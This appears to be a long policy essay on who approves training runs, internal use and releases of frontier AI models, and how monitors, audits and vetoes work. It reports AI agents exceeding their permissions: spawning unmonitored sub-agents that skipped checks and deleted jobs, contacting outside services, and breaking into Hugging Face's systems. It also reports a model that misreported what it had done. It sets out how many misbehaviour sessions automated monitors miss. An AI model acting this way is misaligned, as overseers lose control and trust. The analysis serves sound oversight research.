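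OpenAI set out its procedure in November. Before staff can use a model outside its sandbox, OpenAI tests the model's alignment and how easily a monitor can detect misbehaviour, according to 日本時事新聞. Some tests look for particular failures, such as getting around security restrictions. Others replay records of staff's earlier work with Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to see how the new model tends to behave. Replays are a good choice because they resemble the work the model will do, so the model may find them harder to recognise as tests. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) adds audits designed to expose misalignment.

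Staff then use the model under several limits. OpenAI applies the same filters against cyberattacks and biological weapons that it uses for the public, and it monitors everything the model produces. Codex users must normally turn on a feature that flags risky-looking actions and sends them back for the user to consider. The Safety Advisory Group may examine the decision to deploy, which is weaker than requiring its agreement, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the process. 日本時事新聞 gives no minimum length for the review.

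Conditions like these work only if software enforces them. At Anthropic, an employee whose AI use wasn't monitored gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions, the agent started other agents that skipped the permission checks and were also unmonitored. Anthropic found out after an agent deleted other jobs, apparently by accident. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes wider monitoring of internal agents. It also describes new controls, still being built, to stop staff from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards, and these would probably have helped more here than another approval requirement.

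### Outside reviewers arrive late

In a survey in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Internal Deployments* (2025), OpenAI said that outsiders had finished their safety tests after broad internal deployment. Another company said its outside tests had come before such deployment. The institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, advised OpenAI in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) to evaluate the risks of internal use before deploying a model internally. OpenAI now runs its own tests before internal deployment, but 日本時事新聞 reports that outside testing comes later, before public release.

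Anthropic's Risk Reports have had more outside scrutiny, though also after the fact. In the February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion, which rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. METR (2026) published its findings in May, along with an updated review that anticipated Anthropic's corrections. The criticism evidently improved the report, but it came about three months too late to help anyone decide whether staff should use the model.

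For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the August report. They call their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part of the review, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. They published on 20 October, more than three months after 15 July, the end of the period the report covers. They expect the terms of future reviews to be different.

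Another problem for an approver is that the ratings have no clear consequences. In April, Anthropic judged the overall risk from its Mythos Preview model to be very low, though higher than for earlier models. In August it raised its rating for misalignment to "low". thezvi doubts that "very low", "low" and "medium" have strict definitions. The ratings would be more useful if the company said beforehand which one would keep a model in its sandbox.

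Outsiders could instead examine how a company controls all the models it uses. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers a one-month pilot of this kind at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which examined misalignment risks from the AI agents inside each company. This approach may suit outsiders better than approving one model at a time, because a gap in monitoring affects every model that staff use.

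### When the model makes the research decisions

Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models produced the ratings behind the estimate, so the exact figure is somewhat uncertain, but generous grading is unlikely to explain the whole rise. Anthropic has also said it may require human approval for certain research decisions.

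In one of Anthropic's tests, a model has to find the cause of problems that the company's researchers have already solved. Model 2 succeeded on 62.8%, according to thezvi, and Anthropic thinks a score of about 85% would indicate a model able to replace its research staff. The test leaves out problems that an earlier model could reliably solve, so everyday work is probably easier. Even so, a model that misdiagnoses more than a third of hard problems shouldn't decide how to fix the next training run without a person involved.

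However, no one could approve every action an agent takes. OpenAI had 10,000 agents work together on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. When one of its agents reached an outside chatbot on 20 September, a monitor noticed within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later. OpenAI still took two and a half hours to stop the work. If each of 10,000 agents acted once every 10 seconds, they would take 9 million actions in that time.

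Companies therefore rely on AI to choose which activity people review. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes four automated layers that come before any human response. At Anthropic, Claude models check much of what internal agents do, a second stage removes likely false alarms, and researchers read about 50 transcripts a week. The second stage cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, but thezvi reports that in two cases it also discarded most of the genuine alarms.

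Suppose Heron seriously misbehaves in 20 sessions in a week. The first stage flags 18 of them, along with 9,250 false alarms. Reading all 9,268 transcripts at 10 minutes each would take more than 1,500 hours. The second stage narrows them to 50 false alarms and perhaps eight genuine cases. Researchers can easily read those 58 transcripts, but they would miss 12 of the 20 sessions in which Heron misbehaved.

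A 40% chance of noticing each mistake may be good enough for a recurring fault. If Heron makes the same mistake in five unrelated sessions, the researchers have about a 92% chance of noticing it at least once. But they would probably miss a single harmful action, and could notice it only after Heron had taken it. Human approval is therefore most useful for single decisions with large or lasting effects.

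### Which decisions need a person's signature?

Launching a large training run clearly belongs in this group, whether a person or a model proposes it. Such runs are rare, and the reviewer can use the same plan and security checks as for a run that people designed.

Reward changes are harder to classify. An agent may try hundreds of small changes in an isolated experiment, and approving each one would be pointless. But the reward for a model that staff will later use affects everything that model does. Anthropic discovered that software in several RL runs had accidentally let the reward depend on the model's written reasoning, which can teach a model to hide what it is thinking. The error affected an estimated 5.1% of Mythos Preview's training episodes, and thezvi reports that Anthropic believes it substantially damaged its ability to monitor that model through its reasoning. Requiring approval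 alone would probably not have prevented the error, because nobody had proposed the change. The reviewer would also have needed an automated test showing that the reasoning stayed out of the reward.

Any change that weakens monitoring should need a person's approval, even if it looks minor. A model that decides how closely it is monitored has the same conflict of interest as a controlling family voting on its own deal. Even a well-behaved agent might switch off a slow monitor to finish its task sooner.

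| Decision by an AI agent | Human signature first? | Main check |
|---|---|---|
| Small isolated experiment within an agreed budget | No | An auditor samples the logs |
| Large training run | Yes | Plan, forecast and security |
| Reward for a model that staff will use | Yes | The changed code and an automated test for leaks |
| New source of training data for the next model | Yes | A sample of the data after filtering |
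| Weaker monitoring or wider permissions | Yes | Someone other than the employee running the agent decides |
| Stopping a run | No | A person approves any restart |

The data check should cover the filtered data itself. Anthropic repeatedly trained models on transcripts of misaligned behaviour that it had meant to exclude, partly because of misconfigured filters, and nobody noticed for several generations of models. An approver who saw only the team's statement that it had filtered the data would have given approval.

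Human reviewers can keep up with a list this short. Suppose Heron's agents make 5,000 research decisions a week. Reviewing each one for 15 minutes would take about 31 full-time reviewers. If only 1% need approval, reviewers could spend an hour on each, or 50 hours a week in total. Some requests would wait overnight or over a weekend, but the agents could work on something else in the meantime.

AI can also help the reviewer prepare. Anthropic gave its Mythos 5 model access to internal documents, Slack channels and code, and asked whether the draft Risk Report misrepresented or omitted anything. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the model finished in 24 minutes, and its response began with a note about the model's conflict of interest. A person reading 186 pages at two minutes a page would need more than six hours. However,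 a second model from the same family may miss the same problems as the first. An AI reviewer could therefore reasonably write the dissenting report on a large run, but a person should still make the decision.

Agents could also avoid the list without meaning to, for instance by splitting a large run into many small experiments for efficiency. The budget for unapproved work should therefore cover the total of everything the agents start in a week.

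## What can a final check before release catch?

Model 2 may never face a release review, but companies build most models to sell them. Release is also the oldest and most common point at which developers require approval. When Heron reaches this review, testers can examine the model that customers will use instead of relying on a forecast or an earlier saved model.

### Testing the finished model

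OpenAI's tests of Astra before its release in September 2026 showed that the model could find and use software flaws that nobody had reported, which a pilot run could hardly have predicted. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Its training data might have included those flaws, so OpenAI built a second version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the engine that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two unreported flaws during this test.

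Testers can also attack the safeguards that will protect the public. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But if each attempt were independent, an attacker who tried 20 different tricks would have an 83% chance of getting past Astra's refusals at least once. OpenAI therefore also uses separate programs, called classifiers, to screen for misuse, and watches high-risk accounts across several conversations. A reviewer should ask for tests of all these layers together, because an attacker has to get past every one of them.

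The reviewer can also approve part of a release. OpenAI released Astra but at first gave its most advanced cyber abilities only to a small group of testers.

Delaying release at this stage would cost less than abandoning the model. If Heron would earn $5 billion in its first year, as assumed earlier, a month's delay would cost about $400 million. If the company abandoned Heron, it would lose all of that income and the $1 billion it had spent on training.

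### The drawbacks of waiting until the end

By the time test results arrive, the company may already have set a launch date. In 2024, OpenAI's safety testers realised that they would have little time to test the original GPT-4o. An OpenAI representative told The Washington Post (republished in the Sun Journal) that company leaders had agreed to launch an earlier, already tested version if the tests found anything alarming. This is the company's own account, but the idea is good because a refusal would then make the company give up only the new version's improvements, not the whole launch.

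A release check also can't undo harm inside the lab. In June 2026, the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a few government-approved partners before any wider release. The US government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI agreed and called the arrangement voluntary (Fortune, 2026). The general launch was on 9 July (Holmberg, *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*, 2026).

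The Hugging Face breach, which involved GPT-5.6 Sol, began two days after that date. The government had spent weeks worrying about what outsiders might do with GPT-5.6, and its restrictions did not cover what the model might do inside its developer's own cluster.

### Microsoft's test in India

A release check works only if nobody can launch without it. OpenAI and Microsoft had set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review AI systems before release. Microsoft nevertheless tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India without the board's clearance, according to a New Yorker report described in Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*. OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test. Tasha McCauley, then an OpenAI director, heard about it informally after an OpenAI board meeting at which Sam Altman had not mentioned it.

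Microsoft at first denied to The New York Times that the Indian tests had used GPT-4, but confirmed it after the New Yorker published its investigation. Windows Central reports that OpenAI's lead counsel disputed the magazine's allegations. Microsoft's confirmation establishes which model it tested, but not the rest of the magazine's account, such as who knew about the missing clearance.

"Sydney", the Bing chatbot, became notorious in February 2023 after it told a journalist that it loved him. Fortune (2023) reported that users in India had apparently encountered its faults months earlier. That early test could have been useful to a reviewer, but nobody seems to have acted on the results before the wider launch.

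A company should require approval before anyone outside it uses a model, even in a test limited to one country or a few days, because calling a release a test doesn't make it safer for users. It could enforce this rule in software by preventing its public servers from running a model without a recorded approval.

### From months of testing to days

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had sharply reduced the time it gave people to test its models. The newspaper had spoken to eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* says that testers had six months for GPT-4 but now had days, sometimes less than a week. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* adds that the model being tested at the time was o3 and that OpenAI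 wanted to keep pace with its competitors.

OpenAI's head of preparedness, Johannes Heidecke, replied that automation had helped the company strike "a good balance", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. He had a point, since OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that the company can now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, so its tests have to keep up. OpenAI uses automated tests for this and has experts examine some questions in more depth.

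How much a shorter test misses depends on the kind of fault. Suppose testers working by hand find a serious fault once every 10 days on average. They have a 95% chance of finding it in 30 days, but only 39% in five. If automation makes the search five times as fast, they have a 92% chance in five days. But automation speeds up the search only for faults that somebody has written a test for, so the chance of finding any other equally elusive fault in five days is still 39%.

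A company can also avoid some of the work by deciding that a model doesn't need it. In the same month, OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 without the safety report that usually accompanies its models. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" (*OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report*, 2025). This may have been true, but OpenAI had also said the model beat some of its existing models on certain tests, particularly in programming.

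### The GPT-4o update

Less than two weeks after the Financial Times report, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. OpenAI's tests didn't cover this fault. The model flattered users, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model update that combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

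The update generally did well in automated tests, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of them explicitly named sycophancy, and OpenAI had no test for it in its release process. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users. OpenAI decided that the users' reactions outweighed the testers' doubts and released the update.

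OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was obvious, and the company changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI calls the launch the wrong decision, though that is easier to see afterwards. Suppose one update in 20 is bad, and testers have vague doubts about 80% of the bad updates and 20% of the good ones. An update that raises doubts then has only a 17% chance of being bad, so a reviewer who refused every such update would usually be wrong. But a few more days of testing would have done OpenAI little harm, and somebody could have asked the testers what felt off.

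OpenAI then changed how it approves releases. It promised to approve a model's behaviour explicitly at each launch. It also promised to treat deception, hallucination, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is a tester's impression and the numbers look good. It added sycophancy tests to the process and planned to let volunteers try some updates early. It also promised to announce even subtle updates, since it had not announced this one.

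### Releases that companies held back in 2026

Zeff (2026) reports in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that in September 2026 OpenAI scrapped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after researchers raised concerns during internal testing, including about deception. The model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help, but it wasn't always honest about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools when this might be unsafe.

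Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ayobami, 2026, *OpenAI cancels release of newest model due to safety concerns*). Before the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI had used its deception tests more to track progress than to block launches. The 2025 changes may therefore have made a difference, though agents had also exceeded their permissions over the summer, and OpenAI would have been especially alert to such behavior.

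The refusal was also easier than most. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, notes that OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two other GPT-6 models the week before. OpenAI had new products to sell and expected its next models to be more capable anyway. A company whose only new model failed the same tests would find it much harder to cancel the release.

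Anthropic has held models back because its safeguards weren't ready. In April 2026 it published a report on Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not intend to release to the public. *The Deferral Trap* says Anthropic instead gave selected technology partners access so they could strengthen their defences before others had similar abilities. Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, reports that Anthropic had its first models of this class in February and made them generally available in June, with stronger cyber safeguards. Amodei said that the company had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

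By October, Anthropic was saying that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. The delay may still have helped, because defenders can fix a lot of software in four months, but only if they use the time. A reviewer who delays a release to give defenders time should ask what they will do with it.

In his November essay, Amodei disclosed another pause, separate from the delay to pretraining. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes him as saying that Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers were not good enough. Anthropic had also limited its own staff's use of one model while it did more testing and improved its monitoring.

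Governments can also intervene after a release. Fortune reports that Anthropic disputed a US government order in June but had to take the affected models offline.

### When does an update need fresh approval?

OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in its first year, and concluded from the last that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch". If so, a full review of every update would be the safest rule, but it could overload reviewers. If Heron's developer made 50 updates a year and each full review took two weeks, the reviews would take 100 weeks, so reviewers would have to handle at least two at a time, all year. They would probably start to skim, and urgent fixes would wait in the same queue.

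A company could instead review only the updates that change the model by more than a set amount, but that change is hard to measure. Computing power is a poor measure, for the reasons given earlier about fine-tuning. Comparing the old and new models' answers to the same questions is better, but somebody has to choose the questions, and OpenAI hadn't thought to include any on sycophancy. An update can also change what a model can access without changing the model itself. For example, an agent that works unattended has more opportunities to do harm than the same model answering questions in a chat, so it needs new tests.

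The third approach is to release the update to a few users first, then to more, and withdraw it automatically if something goes wrong. This limits the damage and produces evidence from real use. But OpenAI tested the GPT-4o update on a small number of users first, and they liked it. A rule that withdrew an update when users gave it more thumbs-down would have kept this one, because users can like being flattered. Withdrawal has to depend on a measure of the harm itself, such as how often another model finds bad advice in a sample of conversations.

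Like trials among staff, small public trials can miss rare harms. If an update seriously harms one user in a million, a trial with 100,000 users has a 90% chance of harming nobody. Releasing the update to 500 million people would harm about 500.

The table compares the three rules for some possible updates to Heron.

| Update | Full review every time | Review above a set size of change | Gradual release with automatic withdrawal |
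|---|---|---|---|
| A warmer tone that turns into flattery | Catches it if testers look for flattery | Probably misses it | Catches it if the trigger measures flattery |
| Better hacking skills | Probably catches them | Catches them if "size" includes ability | Too late if an attacker is among the first users |
| Same model, new access to email and payments | Catches the new risks if testers try the new tools | Misses them if "size" means changes to the model | Limits how many people are affected |
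| Urgent fix for a dangerous fault | Delays the fix | Delays a large fix | Delays the fix for most users |

Gradual release works for faults that do a little harm to many people, but abilities that one person could use to do enormous harm are better reviewed before release. A company should therefore require a full review when an update adds a dangerous ability, gives the model new access or weakens a safeguard. If five of Heron's 50 updates did so, the reviews would take 10 weeks a year. The other updates could go out gradually after automated tests, with the previous version ready to be restored. Urgent fixes could go out at once if a reviewer examined them within a few days of release.

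### Open weights cannot be recalled

If a model's weights are public, the developer can't release it to 1% of users first, because one person with a copy can pass it to everyone else. The developer also can't monitor conversations or close an attacker's account. OECD's *OpenAI Delays Release of Open-Source AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2025) reports that OpenAI postponed its open-weight model in July 2025 for more safety tests, and that Altman pointed out that nobody could retract the weights once they were out.

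If a model's weights will be public, the reviewer has to judge what the model could do once someone has removed its safeguards. Qi and colleagues showed that a tiny amount of fine-tuning can be enough to remove them, so how often the original model refuses harmful requests is nearly irrelevant. Testers should fine-tune a copy to be as dangerous as they can make it, give it good tools, and measure that version. They should also compare it with models whose weights are already public. If an attacker can already download something equally capable, another model adds little danger, although developers who each reason this way could still raise the danger a little at a time.

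A developer can get some of the benefit of a gradual release by offering the model through its own servers for a few months before publishing the weights. On the earlier figures for publishing Heron's weights, the model has a 2% chance of being dangerous and a review catches half of such cases, which leaves about 1%. If three months of supervised use would reveal 30% of the remaining cases, and each would cause $20 billion of irreversible harm, waiting would prevent about $60 million of harm on average. The delay is worthwhile if it costs less than that, which it might well do, since customers could already pay to use the model. However, researchers who need the weights would have to wait.

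## Who should sign, and can they refuse?

Choosing an approver means trading knowledge and speed against independence, because the people who know a model best usually have the most to gain from going ahead with it, and people with nothing to gain may never have seen it. Independence also doesn't guarantee the power to stop the work, and some of the most independent bodies in AI have very little of that power.

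### From the research lead to the government

The table gives rough ratings for seven possible approvers. The column on power describes the position in December 2026.

| Approver | Knowledge of the run | Time to answer | Independence | Power to stop work | Decisions it could handle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research lead | Very high | Minutes | None | Can stop the team's own runs | Ordinary pilots, routine fine-tuning, emergency stops |
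| Internal safety group | High | A day to a few weeks | Low, since it has the same employer | OpenAI's group only advises | New training data, RL with tools, trials among staff |
| Responsible officer | Fairly high | Hours to days | Low to moderate | Anthropic's officer approves "relevant" decisions | Restarts after an escape, wider internal use, risky updates |
| Board committee | Moderate, and dependent on briefings | Weeks, or days in an emergency | Moderate to high | OpenAI's committee can halt a release | The largest pretraining runs, major releases, overrides |
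| Trust | Low | Weeks to months | High | Anthropic's trust can act only through the board | Choice of outside reviewers, cases where executives have a conflict of interest |
| Outside evaluator | High on testing, if the company gives access | Days to months | Moderate, since the company usually pays | None | Checking security and test results |
| Government body | Low on the model, high on some threats | Weeks to months | High from the company, lower from politics | The EU can restrict a released model; American reviews are voluntary | Models past the highest thresholds, publication of dangerous weights |

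A research lead can reasonably approve an ordinary pilot alone, but shouldn't be the only judge of the company's largest run after spending perhaps a year preparing it. Anyone on the team should be free to stop a run, because a mistaken one-hour stop wastes only about $100,000 at the cluster price used earlier. Someone outside the team should approve the restart.

A board committee has too little time to review day-to-day training decisions. If it met for three hours a month, it would have 36 hours a year. Reviewing 1,000 post-training runs in that time would leave about two minutes for each. If it reviewed only two large pretraining runs and four major releases, it would have six hours for each, which is enough to read the safety argument and question both the team and a dissenter.

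Government agencies know things that companies don't, such as which groups are trying to build weapons. American agencies have so far reviewed models by agreement with developers. The consultancy EY reports that in May 2026 the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation arranged early access to models from several developers. An executive order of 2 June then created a voluntary review before release, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. The federal AI task force took its first "action" after an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman cited in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026).

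The strength of a government veto would depend on how the law was worded. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the policy group Encode, criticised a draft bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress because it seemed to make it extremely hard for the executive branch to block a model. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepted that the company could have handled the matter better. Amodei's November essay, however, supports a power to block training runs.

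### Approval and oversight at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust mostly have oversight rather than approval power. They can watch, ask questions and perhaps intervene, but the work can proceed without their agreement.

OpenAI's committee got its clearest power from the terms Delaware's attorney general set for the company's 2025 restructuring. It can require safeguards and halt a release, even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. Under the same terms, the committee's chair sits on the board of the non-profit OpenAI Foundation but not on the company's board, which keeps the chair at some distance from the people responsible for profit.

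However, OpenAI's leadership can launch a model without hearing from the committee. The committee can only stop a launch if it learns of a problem in time and decides to act. Its chair testified about two formal requests for delay, which suggests that it sometimes does. The committee's explicit power concerns releases, so it is less clear whether it could stop a pretraining run.

Anthropic's trust elects a majority of the company's directors and works mainly through the board. Trustees could eventually replace directors who ignored a serious danger, but not in time to stop a training run due to start the next day. In April 2026, Anthropic gave the trust the power to request an external review of a Risk Report and to approve the company's choice of reviewers. Anthropic must also brief the trust regularly.

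The trust's power to approve reviewers is real sign-off, but training can continue while the review waits for that approval. Outside reviewers have 30 days to comment on a Risk Report. If the trust asked for a review on the day Heron's pretraining began, the comments could arrive a third of the way through the 90-day run. The trust has to approve the Risk Report itself only when Anthropic relies mainly on the argument that its models add little to existing dangers.

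Either company could turn oversight into approval by adopting a written rule that a particular step, such as its largest training run, can't begin until the body agrees in writing. The rule would need to give the body a deadline to answer, perhaps ten working days. Silence after the deadline should count as a refusal, because otherwise an overloaded body would approve whatever it had no time to read.

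### What makes a refusal effective?

A committee that decides by majority can overrule a worried minority. Suppose five reviewers judge Heron independently, and each has a 40% chance of noticing a real danger and a 5% chance of objecting to a safe model.

| Objections needed to stop the work | Chance of stopping a dangerous model | Chance of stopping a safe model |
|---|---|---|
| One | 92% | 23% |
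| Two | 66% | 2% |
| Three (a majority) | 32% | 0.1% |

A majority rule would let through two-thirds of dangerous models, even though at least one reviewer would notice the danger in nearly all of them. OpenAI's guidelines for RL runs let any one of several senior leaders refuse. If reviewers often raise false alarms, though, a single veto would block many safe runs. A lab could instead let one person pause the work for two weeks and require a second objection to extend the pause. Real reviewers share much of their information, so the three rules would differ less in practice than in this example.

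A veto is worth little if the team can go ahead anyway, as Microsoft reportedly did when it tested GPT-4 in India. The software that assigns jobs to the cluster could block any training run above a set size until the approver enters a key. Anthropic set out a similar plan for model weights in 2024, under which several people would have to authorise access and access would be temporary. The size limit for training runs should apply to the combined size of related runs. Engineers who maintain the cluster could probably still get around the lock, so the approver should automatically receive a record of every large job.

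Reviewers also depend on staff who are willing to report bad news. In March 2026, Anthropic published an updated policy on reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy and protecting people who report them. The update expanded the reporting channels and gave employees a way to ask informally whether something might be a breach, which is useful because an engineer will often be unsure whether a missing test breaks a rule. Having a written policy doesn't mean that employees trust it, as the complaints from OpenAI's dismissed safety employees suggest.

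Publishing the reasons for each decision makes it harder for executives to present a refusal as a technical delay. It also shows whether an approver who never refuses anything is asking hard questions. Some reasons, such as the details of a security flaw, would help an attacker. The company could give the board the full version immediately and publish those details after fixing the flaw.

Most companies will want some way to overrule a refusal. A refusal carries more weight when overruling it has consequences for the people who do it. At OpenAI, leadership can go ahead without the safety advisory group and face almost no consequences. At NASA, one manager waived the same launch constraint six times. A better rule would let only the full board overrule a reviewer, by a recorded vote with written reasons, and would require the company to tell the public within 30 days. Directors could still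 overrule a reviewer in a real emergency, but the record would name each of them.

It should also be hard for the company to replace the reviewer. OpenAI's leadership appoints the members of its advisory group for one year at a time, so a member who annoys the leadership may not be reappointed. Reviewers would find it easier to refuse if they served fixed terms of three or four years and only the board could remove them. The evidence on bank risk officers suggests that pay and rank matter as well.

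### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and xAI and OpenAI's president signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of controls for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

1. Internal controls monitor each model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. Companies should also make sure that their models don't break into other systems.
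2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all these people, oversees them and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

Unlike most of the laws, the accord covers training as well as release. But none of the four layers explicitly gives anyone the power to stop a training run. The board committee comes closest, because a director could argue that the company can't fix a serious problem while training continues. Executives could equally argue that they will fix it during the run.

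The first layer was largely in place when OpenAI's staff investigated the alert on 27 June, since the monitoring had worked and people had looked at the activity. The internal team, the auditor and the board committee might later have found that the staff had made the wrong decision, but the accord would not have required anyone outside the team to agree before the evaluation continued.

The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. Its text allows that laws may eventually make sense, but Trump called it morally binding and said companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and self-police. An administration with those aims has its own reasons to let a risky training run proceed, so it is less credible as a neutral approver. Amodei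 signed but called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said the companies were "accepting responsibility".

Each company agreed to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will aim for an independent board committee to meet by the same date. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Anthropic's postponed pretraining run could therefore begin in January with an auditor hired but no audit completed and no minimum standards in force.

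### Internal and external audits

An approver needs to know whether the controls described in a plan exist and work. Internal auditors are employees or contractors who check this and report directly to the board, so they don't depend on the managers they examine. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, note that this is already standard at listed companies and banks. They compare audits at three levels:

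| Level | What auditors examine | How fast the findings go out of date | Disruption to releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Dangerous abilities, reliability of tests and filters | Fast | High |
| System | Access controls, monitoring, security of weights, incident response | More slowly | Medium |
| Governance | Who decides, release approvals, escalation, overrides | Slowest | Low |

Governance audits are the cheapest kind of audit and the kind that would show whether sign-off is real. An auditor could compare the cluster's records with the list of approvals to find any large run that started without one, examine a few approvals closely to see whether the reviewer had read the evidence, and ask what happened after each refusal. The auditor would learn little about whether Heron itself is dangerous, so a board would also want model tests.

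Gomez and colleagues used 2024 figures to estimate that major releases come about 110 days apart. At that rate, a company audited annually would release about three major models between audits, while quarterly audits would roughly keep pace. The gap between releases is probably shorter now. More frequent audits take time from the safety staff who answer the auditors' questions, so it makes sense to check approval records continuously and review matters that change more slowly, such as the role of the board, once a year.

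One staffing proposal favours a chief audit executive inside the company who brings in outside specialists. This keeps the most sensitive information with a few employees. An outside auditor is more independent of the company but probably sees less.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes grading outside audits from AAL-1 to AAL-4 by how much confidence they justify. AAL-1 matches the best current practice and relies heavily on what the company tells the auditors. At AAL-2, which the paper recommends as a near-term goal for the leading companies, auditors see more private information, take less on trust and look at the company as a whole. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. Nobody yet has the technical or organisational means to audit at AAL-3 or AAL-4.

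The grades would help an approver avoid reading too much into a good result. An AAL-1 audit could support a decision to let staff try Heron under close monitoring, but it would be weak support for publishing the weights of a dangerous model, since the company may have supplied most of the evidence. Brundage and colleagues also propose that findings expire when their assumptions stop being true. For example, an audit of Heron's sandbox would expire once the team gave the model a new tool.

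### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators see more than most auditors do, and METR's access at Anthropic has grown quickly. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR worked largely from drafts, including an unredacted one, and other material that Anthropic shared. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six-person team has company equipment and workspace. Anthropic can still require the team to remove certain sensitive findings.

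METR has already published an assessment of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, a short investigation of the agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems, and a summary of its tests of Claude Opus 5.5, which it ran before the model was deployed. So an outsider can report in time for a decision. But this record is still short, and it is no evidence of what would happen if METR's staff wanted to stop a run and Anthropic disagreed.

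Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff and too little independence, and because Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges compares this with accounting, where having lived with or dated the people under audit would normally count as a conflict of interest.

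He is right about authority. The criticism of the evaluators' independence is also serious, but METR has publicly told Anthropic that the company's evidence didn't support its conclusion, and Anthropic then planned corrections. So evaluators seem able to embarrass the company, which has some value but is much weaker than a bank supervisor's power to impose penalties.

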